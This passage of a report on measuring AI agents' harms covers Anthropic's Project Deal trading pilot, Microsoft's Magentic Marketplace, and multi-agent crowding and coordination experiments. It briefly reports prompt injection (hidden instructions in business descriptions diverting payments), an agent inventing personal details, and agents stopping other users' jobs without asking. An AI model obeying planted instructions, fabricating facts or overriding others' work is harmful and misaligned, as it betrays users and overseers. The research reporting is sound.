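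Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the regulator, through the Yellow Card scheme in Britain or MedWatch in the United States. American manufacturers have 15 days to pass on reports of serious reactions that the drug's label doesn't mention. The reports don't reveal how many people took the drug without trouble, so statisticians compare the mix of complaints instead:

Reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

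If liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about one drug (40 of 2,000) and 0.5% of the reports about all others (5,000 of a million), the ratio is 4. That is a reason to investigate, though alarming news coverage can also produce a rush of reports. Researchers then use large sets of insurance and medical records to compare people who took the drug with people who didn't. If the danger proves real, the regulator can require a warning, restrict who may take the drug or remove it from sale.

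### What exists for AI agents

AI companies have some advantages over drug companies here. They can record what an agent does for each user, they know how many people use each version, and they can withdraw a version from everyone in about a day. They could also leave a small random group of users on the old version for several months after each release and compare the two groups to look for harms that develop slowly.

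Since the GPT-4o update, OpenAI has begun searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and parents can receive alerts about their children. The company can also revoke access when it detects someone trying to plan violence. In February 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if the adult seemed to need support.

These safeguards have not always worked. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report on failed alerts. The few people at OpenAI who review troubling messages cannot keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

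Agents have no equivalent of the regulator's shared collection of reports. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rates when they choose to, using their own definitions and software. OpenAI counts users per week and Anthropic counts conversations, so nobody can tell from their figures which chatbot is safer. European law requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths, to the authorities, but a missed rent payment or a family quarrel over an agent's email probably wouldn't qualify. The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories, and journalists are more likely to cover one death than 10,000 bad purchases.

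Lawsuits can force companies to disclose what they knew, but they are slow and begin after someone has been hurt. A California court has coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

A reporting scheme for agents would have to record more than a drug scheme does. A patient can usually identify a tablet by its name and dose, but someone reporting a harm from a dot would also need to give the date, the model it was running on and the accounts it could use, since the model and accounts may have changed since the previous week. The company has that information, so the simplest way to report it would be a button that sends it to an independent body along with the user's complaint.

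Such a button would not help people who have no agent. Relatives can file a Yellow Card report about a patient's medicine, but a landlord or shop assistant who has trouble with somebody else's agent may not know which company made it. If every agent had to identify its maker when it wrote to or phoned someone, they would at least know whom to name in a complaint.

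## An office market where AI agents traded for 69 employees

Users liked the flattering ChatGPT update, but nobody can say how much worse off it left them. That kind of loss is easier to measure in trading, because the same bicycle can be sold twice with a different AI agent each time, and the two prices can be compared in dollars. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when the company tried this with its own employees.

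### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a system prompt for their agent. Everyone had $100 to spend. Afterwards, the company paid each person that amount as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

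The agents traded in Slack, the company's chat platform. Software called on them in random order, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They had no set bargaining procedure and never went back to their users for approval. Anthropic adds that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

The company ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not learn which it was until they had answered a survey. They then brought in their things and swapped them according to the deals made in that run.

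In the real run, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The goods included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. 46% of survey respondents said they would pay for a service like this.

Anthropic didn't run the same market without agents, so it is unclear how many of the 186 deals colleagues would have made through a noticeboard. At least one probably wouldn't have happened, because the man who received a snowboard already owned the same model.

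### What the stronger model was worth

Employees in the mixed runs were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, so the comparison between the two models is much more reliable than any conclusion drawn from the 186 deals alone.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
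| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The results for the chance of a sale and for satisfaction are not statistically significant at the 5% level. Anthropic estimated the effect on the number of deals by comparing people with themselves, so everyone who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other was in effect the subject of a very short N-of-1 trial. It estimated the price effects by comparing the same item across runs, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. Each price effect is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

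The price estimates cover only items that sold, and agents decided which deals to make. Anthropic concedes that if Opus agents found better opportunities, the estimates may overstate the model's effect on price.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that weaker agents get worse prices. In its simulated consumer negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. The gap in the office market was several times larger, possibly because a second-hand bike has no list price, which leaves more room to haggle.

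Some participants had told their agents to be tough, including one who wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for that. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about models because people chose their own instructions. Those who asked for toughness may have been harder to please, or may have had goods that were harder to price.

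### A loss that users did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people who ranked the runs had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred what they got with Opus, and 11 what they got with Haiku.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. This fairly summarizes the ratings, but the survey was too small to show that people noticed nothing. Of 28 people, 17 preferred their Opus run, and at least 20 would have had to for the result to be statistically significant. The true share among such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 79%. The satisfaction scores are also compatible with Opus users being up to about 0.7 points happier on the seven-point scale.

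The fairness averages are closer, but their meaning depends on what the ends of the scale stood for. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, someone who did badly as both buyer and seller could rate their purchases 3 and their sales 5, and the average would be 4, the same as if every deal had been fair. This problem doesn't arise if the ends meant unfair to the user and unfair to the other party.

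Eight of the 69 employees never started the survey and another nine didn't finish it, though all 61 who started reached the question about ranking the runs. If the 46% who would pay were 24 of the 52 who finished, the share among all 69 could be anywhere from 35% to 59%, depending on what the other 17 thought.

Even so, these participants were far better placed to notice a loss than an ordinary user would be, because Anthropic showed them their results from all four runs before they answered. The owner of the folding bike could in principle see that it sold for $38 in one run and $65 in another. A customer whose agent sells a bike for $38 sees only that price. She has no reason to be dissatisfied, and if she kept a diary of her week with the agent, she would record the sale as a success.

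The sums were also small. For someone who made five deals, the price effects add up to about $13, which is easy to overlook beside the pleasure of buying or selling a bike. The same proportion of a year's rent would matter a great deal, but the tenant would still see only the rent her agent had agreed to. More detailed questions about her satisfaction would not help much, because she would not know what rent another agent would have negotiated. A developer can find that out by assigning models at random and comparing prices for identical goods, as Anthropic did.

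### When both sides have the better agent

It would be natural to conclude that everyone should have Opus. For any one participant that is right, at least on price. But a bargaining advantage is largely a transfer from the other side. If a buyer values an item at *v*, the seller values it at *c* and they agree on a price *p*, then

Buyer's gain + seller's gain = (*v* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*) = *v* − *c*

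and the price drops out. Suppose, with invented valuations, that the bike was worth $90 to its buyer and $30 to its seller. At $38 the buyer gains $52 and the seller $8. At $65 they gain $25 and $35. The total is $60 both times.

The effects on price therefore nearly cancel out when everyone upgrades. The next table applies Anthropic's estimates to a person who sells one item and buys another, with a market where everybody has Haiku as the baseline.

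| Who has Opus | Price received | Price paid | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this person | +$2.68 | −$2.45 | +$5.13 |
| Everyone | +$0.23 | +$0.23 | $0 |
| Everyone except this person | −$2.45 | +$2.68 | −$5.13 |

If *a* now stands for having Opus instead of Haiku, the rows show Y(1,0), Y(1,1) and Y(0,1), each minus Y(0,0). The individual effect of Opus is $5.13 whether nobody else has it or everybody does, while the full-deployment effect on price is zero. If Opus cost an extra dollar for each such pair of trades, every participant would be right to pay it, but once everyone did, each would be a dollar worse off than if they had all used Haiku.

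This calculation extends the estimates to an all-Haiku market, which Anthropic did not run, and assumes that a strong seller gains equally against strong and weak buyers. The average prices in the mixed runs suggest that it gains more against weak ones. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18 and to other Opus agents for $18.63. The blogger dgallitelli, who draws on Anthropic's technical appendix, gives $18.84 for sales from Haiku to Opus and $19.69 for sales between two Haiku agents. These averages cover different items, so they are only a rough guide, but they were similar when both sides used the same model and higher when a Haiku agent bought from an Opus agent.

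The cancelling also depends on people both buying and selling, as the office employees did. Shoppers mostly buy, so if retailers use expensive agents and their customers use cheap ones, the transfer goes from customer to retailer every time.

### Did better agents produce more trade?

When someone sells a bike he never rides to a colleague who will ride it, both are better off, so a deal that would not otherwise have happened is a gain for the office. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. But they might have got those deals by reaching buyers before the Haiku agents did, in which case the office as a whole gained nothing.

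Comparing whole runs can help here, because in an all-Opus run there are no Haiku users to take deals from. The four runs produced 782 deals altogether. The figures dgallitelli gives for the four pairings of models add up to 364. They must come from the two mixed runs, since they include only 115 deals between Opus agents and the real run alone had 186. That leaves 418 deals for the two all-Opus runs, or 209 per run, compared with 182 per mixed run.

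If Opus agents had merely taken deals away from Haiku agents, an all-Opus run should also have produced about 182 deals. If each person's number of deals had depended only on their own agent, switching the Haiku half to Opus would have given roughly 35 people about two more deals each. Each deal involves two people, so the total would have risen by about 36, to 218.

The two all-Opus runs produced 186 deals, close to the first prediction, and 232, above the second. Both runs had the same people, goods and model, and differed only in whether staff could watch. The average suggests a real gain in trade, but four runs cannot establish it when two such similar runs vary this much.

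The number of deals is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since buying the duplicate snowboard counts as a deal. In Anthropic's interviews, people were asked for both buying and selling prices, so researchers could add up *v* − *c* over all the deals in each run and compare the totals between runs.

Agents can also create gains by bargaining over terms other than price. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which sets out a test for negotiating agents, shows that such terms can increase the combined benefit when one side cares about them more than the other. For example, a seller with an empty garage may not mind storing a bike until Friday, while the buyer would find it very inconvenient to collect it on Tuesday. One pair of agents in the office arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog for free, so they had no price to negotiate.

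### Friendly colleagues

Anthropic calls the project a pilot with a self-selected pool, and jokes that volunteers needed "a possibly abnormal willingness" to let AI play an influential role in their lives. Volunteer bias has little effect on the comparison of Opus with Haiku, because both models served the same pool. It is a bigger problem for the finding that 46% would pay, and for any guess about how well a short interview would work for people who don't work at an AI company.

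The company also says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The traders were colleagues who would meet to exchange the goods, and one participant told his agent that he wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler". Firms selling to strangers would have other incentives, and might design their listings to catch agents' attention. They might also hide instructions in the listings that make a buyer's agent act against the buyer, which is known as prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't report any such attack, but friendly colleagues had little reason to try one.

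A mistake that was harmless in this market might do harm elsewhere. While arranging the day with the dog, one agent made up details about moving into a new home. Nobody minded and the outing went ahead, but an agent that invented a change of address during an insurance claim could get its user into serious trouble.

In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books after a chat of about five minutes. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could measure success without relying on satisfaction. The agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users, not because they traded badly.

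The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Repetition addresses the variation between identical runs, two of which produced 186 and 232 deals, and it takes no more of the participants' time because the agents already have their interviews. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. Agents told to be ruthless still did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

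Those cooperative agents let their users down if alignment means serving the agent's own user, but they may have done well if it means serving everyone affected. Anthropic seems to be weighing the same question for its products. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company has been asking law firms how lawyers look after a client while still reaching fair outcomes, and is working on norms for negotiations between models.

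### A larger market with invented customers

A simulation can include more traders, and dishonest ones, without risking anyone's money. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for businesses, messaged the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. All of them were invented, and they were buying or selling either Mexican food or building work.

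Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement, and the customer's benefit was

Benefit = value × fit − price

Here fit is 1 for a complete match and 0 for anything less, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal's average price is $15, a customer who pays that price gains $15 if the restaurant is a complete match and loses $15 if it lacks the outdoor seating they wanted.

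When agents had to search for themselves, those built on leading commercial models did better than either choosing at random among businesses with the right menu or choosing the cheapest of them without checking the extras. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

When the list of search results in the larger restaurant market grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first.

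The first offer to arrive had a large advantage, with agents accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers most in the building market, accepted the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%.

The researchers also planted false claims and hidden instructions in some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all the payments to the dishonest business when given hidden instructions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may be harder to fool and better at comparing offers. Still, the results show that a trial in a friendly market can miss this weakness, since an agent that falls for such tricks would have looked competent among Anthropic's volunteers.

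The simulation's main measure counts only customers' benefit, so a meal that costs $2 less registers as a $2 gain even though the restaurant receives $2 less. If only the buyers in Project Deal upgraded their agents, the price effects would register purely as gains on that measure. But a better agent could also prevent purchases that fail to meet the customer's needs, which would reduce waste without taking anything from a competent seller.

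Bansal and colleagues also kept the market fixed, so businesses could not learn from what sold. In a real market, they would soon discover that a fast reply wins more customers than a better meal. Speed is a relative advantage, like having Opus when others have Haiku. A restaurant that answers first takes customers from its rivals, but if every restaurant pays for a faster system, still only one can answer first. A pilot with a few agents among thousands of human diners would give restaurants no reason to start competing on speed.

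## AI agents that share roads, budgets and bookings

In Project Deal, most of what a better agent gained on price came at a colleague's expense. Crowding is worse because when too many agents pick the same road or restaurant, everyone there loses and nobody gains. Few people have agents yet, so researchers study crowding by putting groups of agents into games and simulated offices.

### Fifty commuters and two roads

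Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 AI agents commute to work for 60 simulated days. There are two identical roads, and each morning every agent picks one without knowing what the others will do. If *n* of the *N* commuters take a road, each of them spends this long on it:

Travel time = 20 + 80 × *n*/*N* minutes

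That is about 20 minutes on an almost empty road, 60 on a road with half the traffic and 100 if everyone is there. If *p* is the share of commuters on one road, the average for all commuters that day is

*p* × (20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*) × (20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 60 + 160 × (*p* − ½)²

Over many days, the mean travel time is 60 minutes plus 160 times the average of (*p* − ½)², where *p* is the share of commuters on one road. An even split is fastest. A given uneven split adds the same time whether the larger group stays on one road or switches between the two. If fifty commuters each tossed a coin to choose a road, they would average 60.8 minutes.

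Every agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, running without step-by-step reasoning. It knew the rules, its own roads and travel times for the previous five days, and whatever the morning's traffic broadcast contained. Ezaki and colleagues tried four broadcasts, with ten runs of each:

| Daily broadcast | Mean travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth |
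| Both roads' travel times from the day before | 71 minutes | About 70% chose the road that had been faster |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | Split fairly evenly |
| The tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | About 96% crowded onto one road, and most stayed there |

According to the warning, many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. The agents all stayed off that road to avoid the congestion, which left it nearly empty. The next morning's broadcast named the same road, and the agents avoided it again.

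If 47 agents are on one road and three on the other, the 47 each take 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched would share the other road with three agents and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving more than an hour. Hardly any agents switched, although each had a record of its own slow trips. In a version with 20 commuters, the few agents that reached the empty road went back to the crowded one the next day. All ten runs continued to day 100, and every group stayed crowded onto one road.

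A single driver can reasonably expect everyone else to take the advice. In one run that the researchers examined closely, 89% of the agents' one-sentence explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. Every agent was instructed to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged such explanations.

### What happens when only some agents get the warning

Ezaki and colleagues also gave the tip and warning to some agents in a group of 20 and yesterday's travel times to the rest:

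| Agents warned, out of 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time (minutes) | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

Suppose a developer wants to add the warning to its agents' traffic information and tries it on a quarter of them first. The average trip gets six minutes shorter, but full release makes it 24 minutes longer than at the start. A developer who extrapolated from the trial would expect full release to save 24 minutes and bring the average down to 47, which is impossible because even a perfect split averages 60. If the developer checked again at half, it would still find trips two minutes shorter than at the start.

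The warning helps at first because it corrects an opposite mistake. Among agents that see yesterday's times, about 70% choose the road that was less crowded, which is too many. Among warned agents, only about 4% do. If both groups keep these habits when mixed, and a share *x* gets the warning, the share choosing that road is

0.70 × (1 − *x*) + 0.04 × *x*

which equals one half when *x* is about 0.3. Beyond that point, further warnings only add to the crowd on the other road. In groups of 50, the best result the researchers saw was 63.5 minutes with 12 agents warned, and the benefit had disappeared by the time 31 were. The formula gets the shape right but predicts less crowding near the best point than there was.

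An A/B test would also mislead the developer. When the mix of warned and unwarned agents keeps the roads balanced, both roads take an hour, so the test shows no difference between the two groups, even though the warning has shortened everyone's trip. With three-quarters of the agents warned, the formula gives about 82 minutes for warned agents and 51 for the others. The test would then show clear harm, but only after most agents had received the warning.

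### People on the same roads

Next, 240 people recruited online played in groups of 20. Half the groups saw yesterday's travel times and half saw the tip and warning. Both sets of groups averaged about 62 minutes, the same as a group of 20 would average by tossing coins. Groups of 20 agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

People varied much more than the agents did. Of the 119 people who got the warning and later answered a question about their strategy, 38 said they usually took the faster-looking road, and 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch. Those habits roughly cancelled out. Of the 100 agents that got the warning, 98 took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because people earned a bonus for shorter trips and their instructions didn't ask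 them to think about other drivers' reactions.

In the last experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with agents. Every group had 20 members and received the warning.

| Agents in the group | How often people took the recommended road | People's mean time | Agents' mean time | Everyone's mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
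| 15 | 91% | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. They did this without knowing how many agents there were. Their average guess for the agents' share was between 63% and 69%, both when the true share was a quarter and when it was three-quarters. Their choices helped the whole group, whose trips took 71 minutes on average, compared with 96 in an all-agent group. But a traffic department that looked only at the 71-minute average would not notice that the agents' trips took almost twice as long as the people's.

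If each agent were travelling for a customer, the customers would lose time by delegating. A single-user trial could detect this only after enough other people had adopted agents. With five agents in the group, agents and people have almost the same travel times, so an early adopter who alternated weeks with and without the agent would notice little difference. With 15 agents, the same trial would show a loss of more than half an hour per trip. Non-users gain here because they can take routes the agents don't, whereas in the invented town at the start of this report, they suffered most from everyone else's agents.

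Crowding grew with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups. The trend is statistically significant if the sets are independent, but some of them shared recruitment sessions. If sets that shared a session count as one unit, there are too few units for any result to reach significance.

### Other models and other wordings

Complete lock-in depended on the model, whether it could reason, and how the warning was worded. The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash away from the recommended road, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes respectively, and neither model's groups locked onto one road. GPT-5.4 mini no longer locked in once the researchers let it reason, though the warning still added 3 minutes at low reasoning effort and 12 at medium. One rewording of the warning also produced milder crowding.

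More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this either. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, locked in at its default reasoning setting when given only the tip, and averaged 92 minutes. In the run the researchers examined, 88% of its explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, so the agents seem to have come up with the warning themselves.

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports similar differences in a game where agents moved around a circle. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries of the others' positions but not when they read histograms. In one version of the game, Claude agents did the opposite. The 95 minutes are specific to one model, one message and a toy game with two identical roads and immediate feedback, so a developer has to test the model and wording it plans to release.

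### One agent for everyone or one each

The commuting agents couldn't talk to each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether being able to talk helps, using four simulated settings. Researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs, programmers tried to get fixes into a software release, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of people shared a food order or a booking. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In others each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. Every request was simple enough for current models to handle by themselves.

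| Setting and measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent each (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release: value of fixes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
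| Shared orders and bookings: one user's particular request honoured | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

With the shared budget, the main problem was that no agent took charge. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Paliskara and colleagues added an extra agent as team leader and told it to rank jobs strictly by value. In groups of four and eight, teams with this leader did better than the coordinator. But the coordinator hadn't received that instruction, so the leader's advantage may come from the instruction rather than from the way the team was organized.

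At the clinic, agents often put urgent patients on a waiting list or booked them for a later day, because a same-day appointment meant moving someone else. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5 when the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. In the runs available for comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them, perhaps because the agents could already read shared patient notes.

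In one of the food orders, four colleagues have $92 between them. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has asked his agent in a note not to spend the team's money on the expensive certified gluten-free dishes, since two plain side dishes will do. That plan costs $91.90 and feeds everyone. It fails if another agent orders him a main course, or places the order before reading the message about his request. Across all the orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but it had received the request before paying in only 47% to 67% of cases.

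House rules helped somewhat, raising the share of honoured requests to 58% for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5. Blocking checkout while an agent had unread messages looked more promising. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73% succeeded with this block, compared with 46% without it. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, although a leader had helped a lot with the shared budget.

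A coordinator isn't always possible, since one diner may use Muse and another a dot. It also serves the group, and someone who wants an agent on their own side may object. Individual users can also lose out when the group scores well. In the budget setting, agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher.

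The four cases of failed teamwork are failures even if an agent only has to serve its own user. Darius's agent correctly identified what he wanted but often could not get it for him. A trial with Darius alone, ordering from his own budget, would probably have gone perfectly.

### Nine jobs and two servers

Sharing accurate information can also cause crowding. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents send computing jobs to two servers before a deadline. The larger server has recovered from a breakdown, but the official status report still lists it as unavailable.

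In the main test, nine agents each have one job left and one chance to submit it. The larger server can complete six jobs and the smaller one two. All nine agents can see from a record of a successful request that the larger server is working again. The group would complete eight jobs if seven agents used the larger server and two used the smaller one. But agents built on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to the larger server and completed about six. Agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed fewer than five.

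As on the roads, an agent could have gained by choosing differently from the others. If the other eight all choose the larger server, the ninth would have a 6 in 9 chance of a place there but would be sure of one at the smaller server. Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine were competing did not remove the crowding.

The researchers then added an unexplained number to each agent's prompt. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each agent got a different one.

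| Mean jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Both arrangements gave each of the same 24 numbers to nine agents, so the two sets of prompts were identical and only the grouping differed. Sol agents chose the larger server 160 times out of 216 when groups shared a number and 158 times when they didn't. Yet one arrangement completed about two more jobs per group, a difference that someone studying the agents one at a time would miss.

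Sol seems to have treated the number as a private die roll. In a separate test, it never chose the smaller server when the number was below 0.7 and usually did when it was higher. Nine agents with the same number therefore tend to make the same choice. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), found that reasoning agents applied similar cut-offs to identification codes.

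Choosing at random can't completely fix the problem. If each of the nine agents independently picks the larger server with the best possible probability, about 74%, the group completes 7.40 jobs on average, because too many agents sometimes still pick the same server. To complete eight every time, someone has to assign the places.

Crowding also costs nothing when there is enough room or time. If *n* jobs are waiting, the two servers can complete *a* and *b* jobs per round and *h* rounds remain, sending everything to the first server loses

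min(*n*, *h* × (*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *h* × *a*) jobs

With nine jobs, one round, and two servers that can take six jobs and two jobs, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With only six jobs, or with a second round, the loss is zero. Haiku's results matched this formula exactly. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) makes the related point that when devices compete for things like charging slots, whether more sophisticated agents help or harm depends on the ratio of capacity to agents, which a developer can know before release.

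### Why copies of one model get in each other's way

The roads and the servers share a mechanism. Copies of one model that receive the same information have the same probability of each choice. Call the probability of taking a particular road *q*. If *N* copies choose independently, their expected travel time is

60 + 160 × [(*q* − ½)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*N*]

The last term, which comes from chance, shrinks as the group grows, but the squared term, which comes from the model's leaning, does not. With 50 agents and *q* = 0.04, the leaning accounts for 34 minutes of lost time and chance for about seven seconds. A group of people can average one half even if every member has a strong habit, because their habits differ. Copies of one model share a habit, so the whole group leans the same way.

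In a trial with a single user, an agent that always avoids the recommended road does no harm. If the 49 other people on the roads split evenly, its trip takes about an hour whichever road it picks. Its user could keep a diary for a year without recording a problem.

The same similarity helps when agents need to agree. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When they rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Meta may therefore be right that a large network of Muses would be good at some joint tasks, such as settling on a meeting place, but the same network may be bad at spreading its users across a city's restaurants.

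Ballestero and colleagues found that using different models reduced matching, as did giving copies of one model different personas. Using different models may help less as models improve. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker ones from the same company. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a single system can combine several different algorithms and do at least as well as if people used them separately. The private numbers that helped Sol and Gemini similarly added variety within a single model, by making its copies behave differently.

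Similarity between agents explains the budget and booking results less well. Copies of the same model might all wait for another agent to act, which would fit the falling participation among Sonnet 5 agents. But an unread message about a gluten-free dinner is a communication failure that could happen between agents with nothing in common.

### What a simulation can test before release

A developer can test every saturation from 0 to 100% in a simulated population, but not with its customers. The two-road curve shows why testing a single saturation isn't enough. The developer can also repeat the same day with one sentence changed, and record travel times separately for people and agents. The main two-road experiment used 118,000 short answers from a small model and no volunteers. Richer simulations need far more computation. One run through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together*, with a team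 of Opus 5 agents, processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Even a good simulation leaves out the users. Ezaki and colleagues' commuting agents differed only in their recent trips and in a sentence about how much they minded slow traffic. Real customers would give their agents very different instructions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated in person. Differences between users might therefore spread agents out even without random numbers. It is unclear how much this would happen on a road, where nearly everyone wants the same thing.

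Prices and habits also adjust. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market where agents crowded together on the first day about as badly as studies of fixed games would predict. Whether they stayed crowded depended on the market's rules for prices, capacity and ratings, not on which models the agents used. A restaurant with a long queue can raise its prices, and a commuter whose agent keeps choosing the slow road can switch it off, which nobody in the two-road game could do.

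A simulation may also produce a different result next month. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated one of their server tests with identical prompts on other days in October 2026, the share of Luna agents that chose the recovered server without seeing the success record ranged from 27% to 52%. A developer can change a message before release because of a bad result. But it would have to vary the share of real people who have the agent to find out how much time or money people would gain or lose.

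## Job-search help and its effect on people who did not get it

Economists in France have already run the kind of trial that AI agents would need. Starting in 2007, they varied the share of young job seekers in each area who were offered intensive counselling, then tracked both those who were offered it and those who were not. The counsellors were human, but an agent that writes applications or hunts for appointments raises the same problem, because helping one person get a job or an appointment may leave someone else without one.

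### How a saturation design works

In a saturation design, researchers randomise twice. They first assign each town a saturation, the share of people there who will receive the treatment. Then they choose at random which people there receive it. Some towns get a saturation of zero and serve as the comparison group. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) cites a proposal from 2000 for such two-stage experiments. Researchers have since used them to study cash transfers, school vouchers and loans, according to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026).

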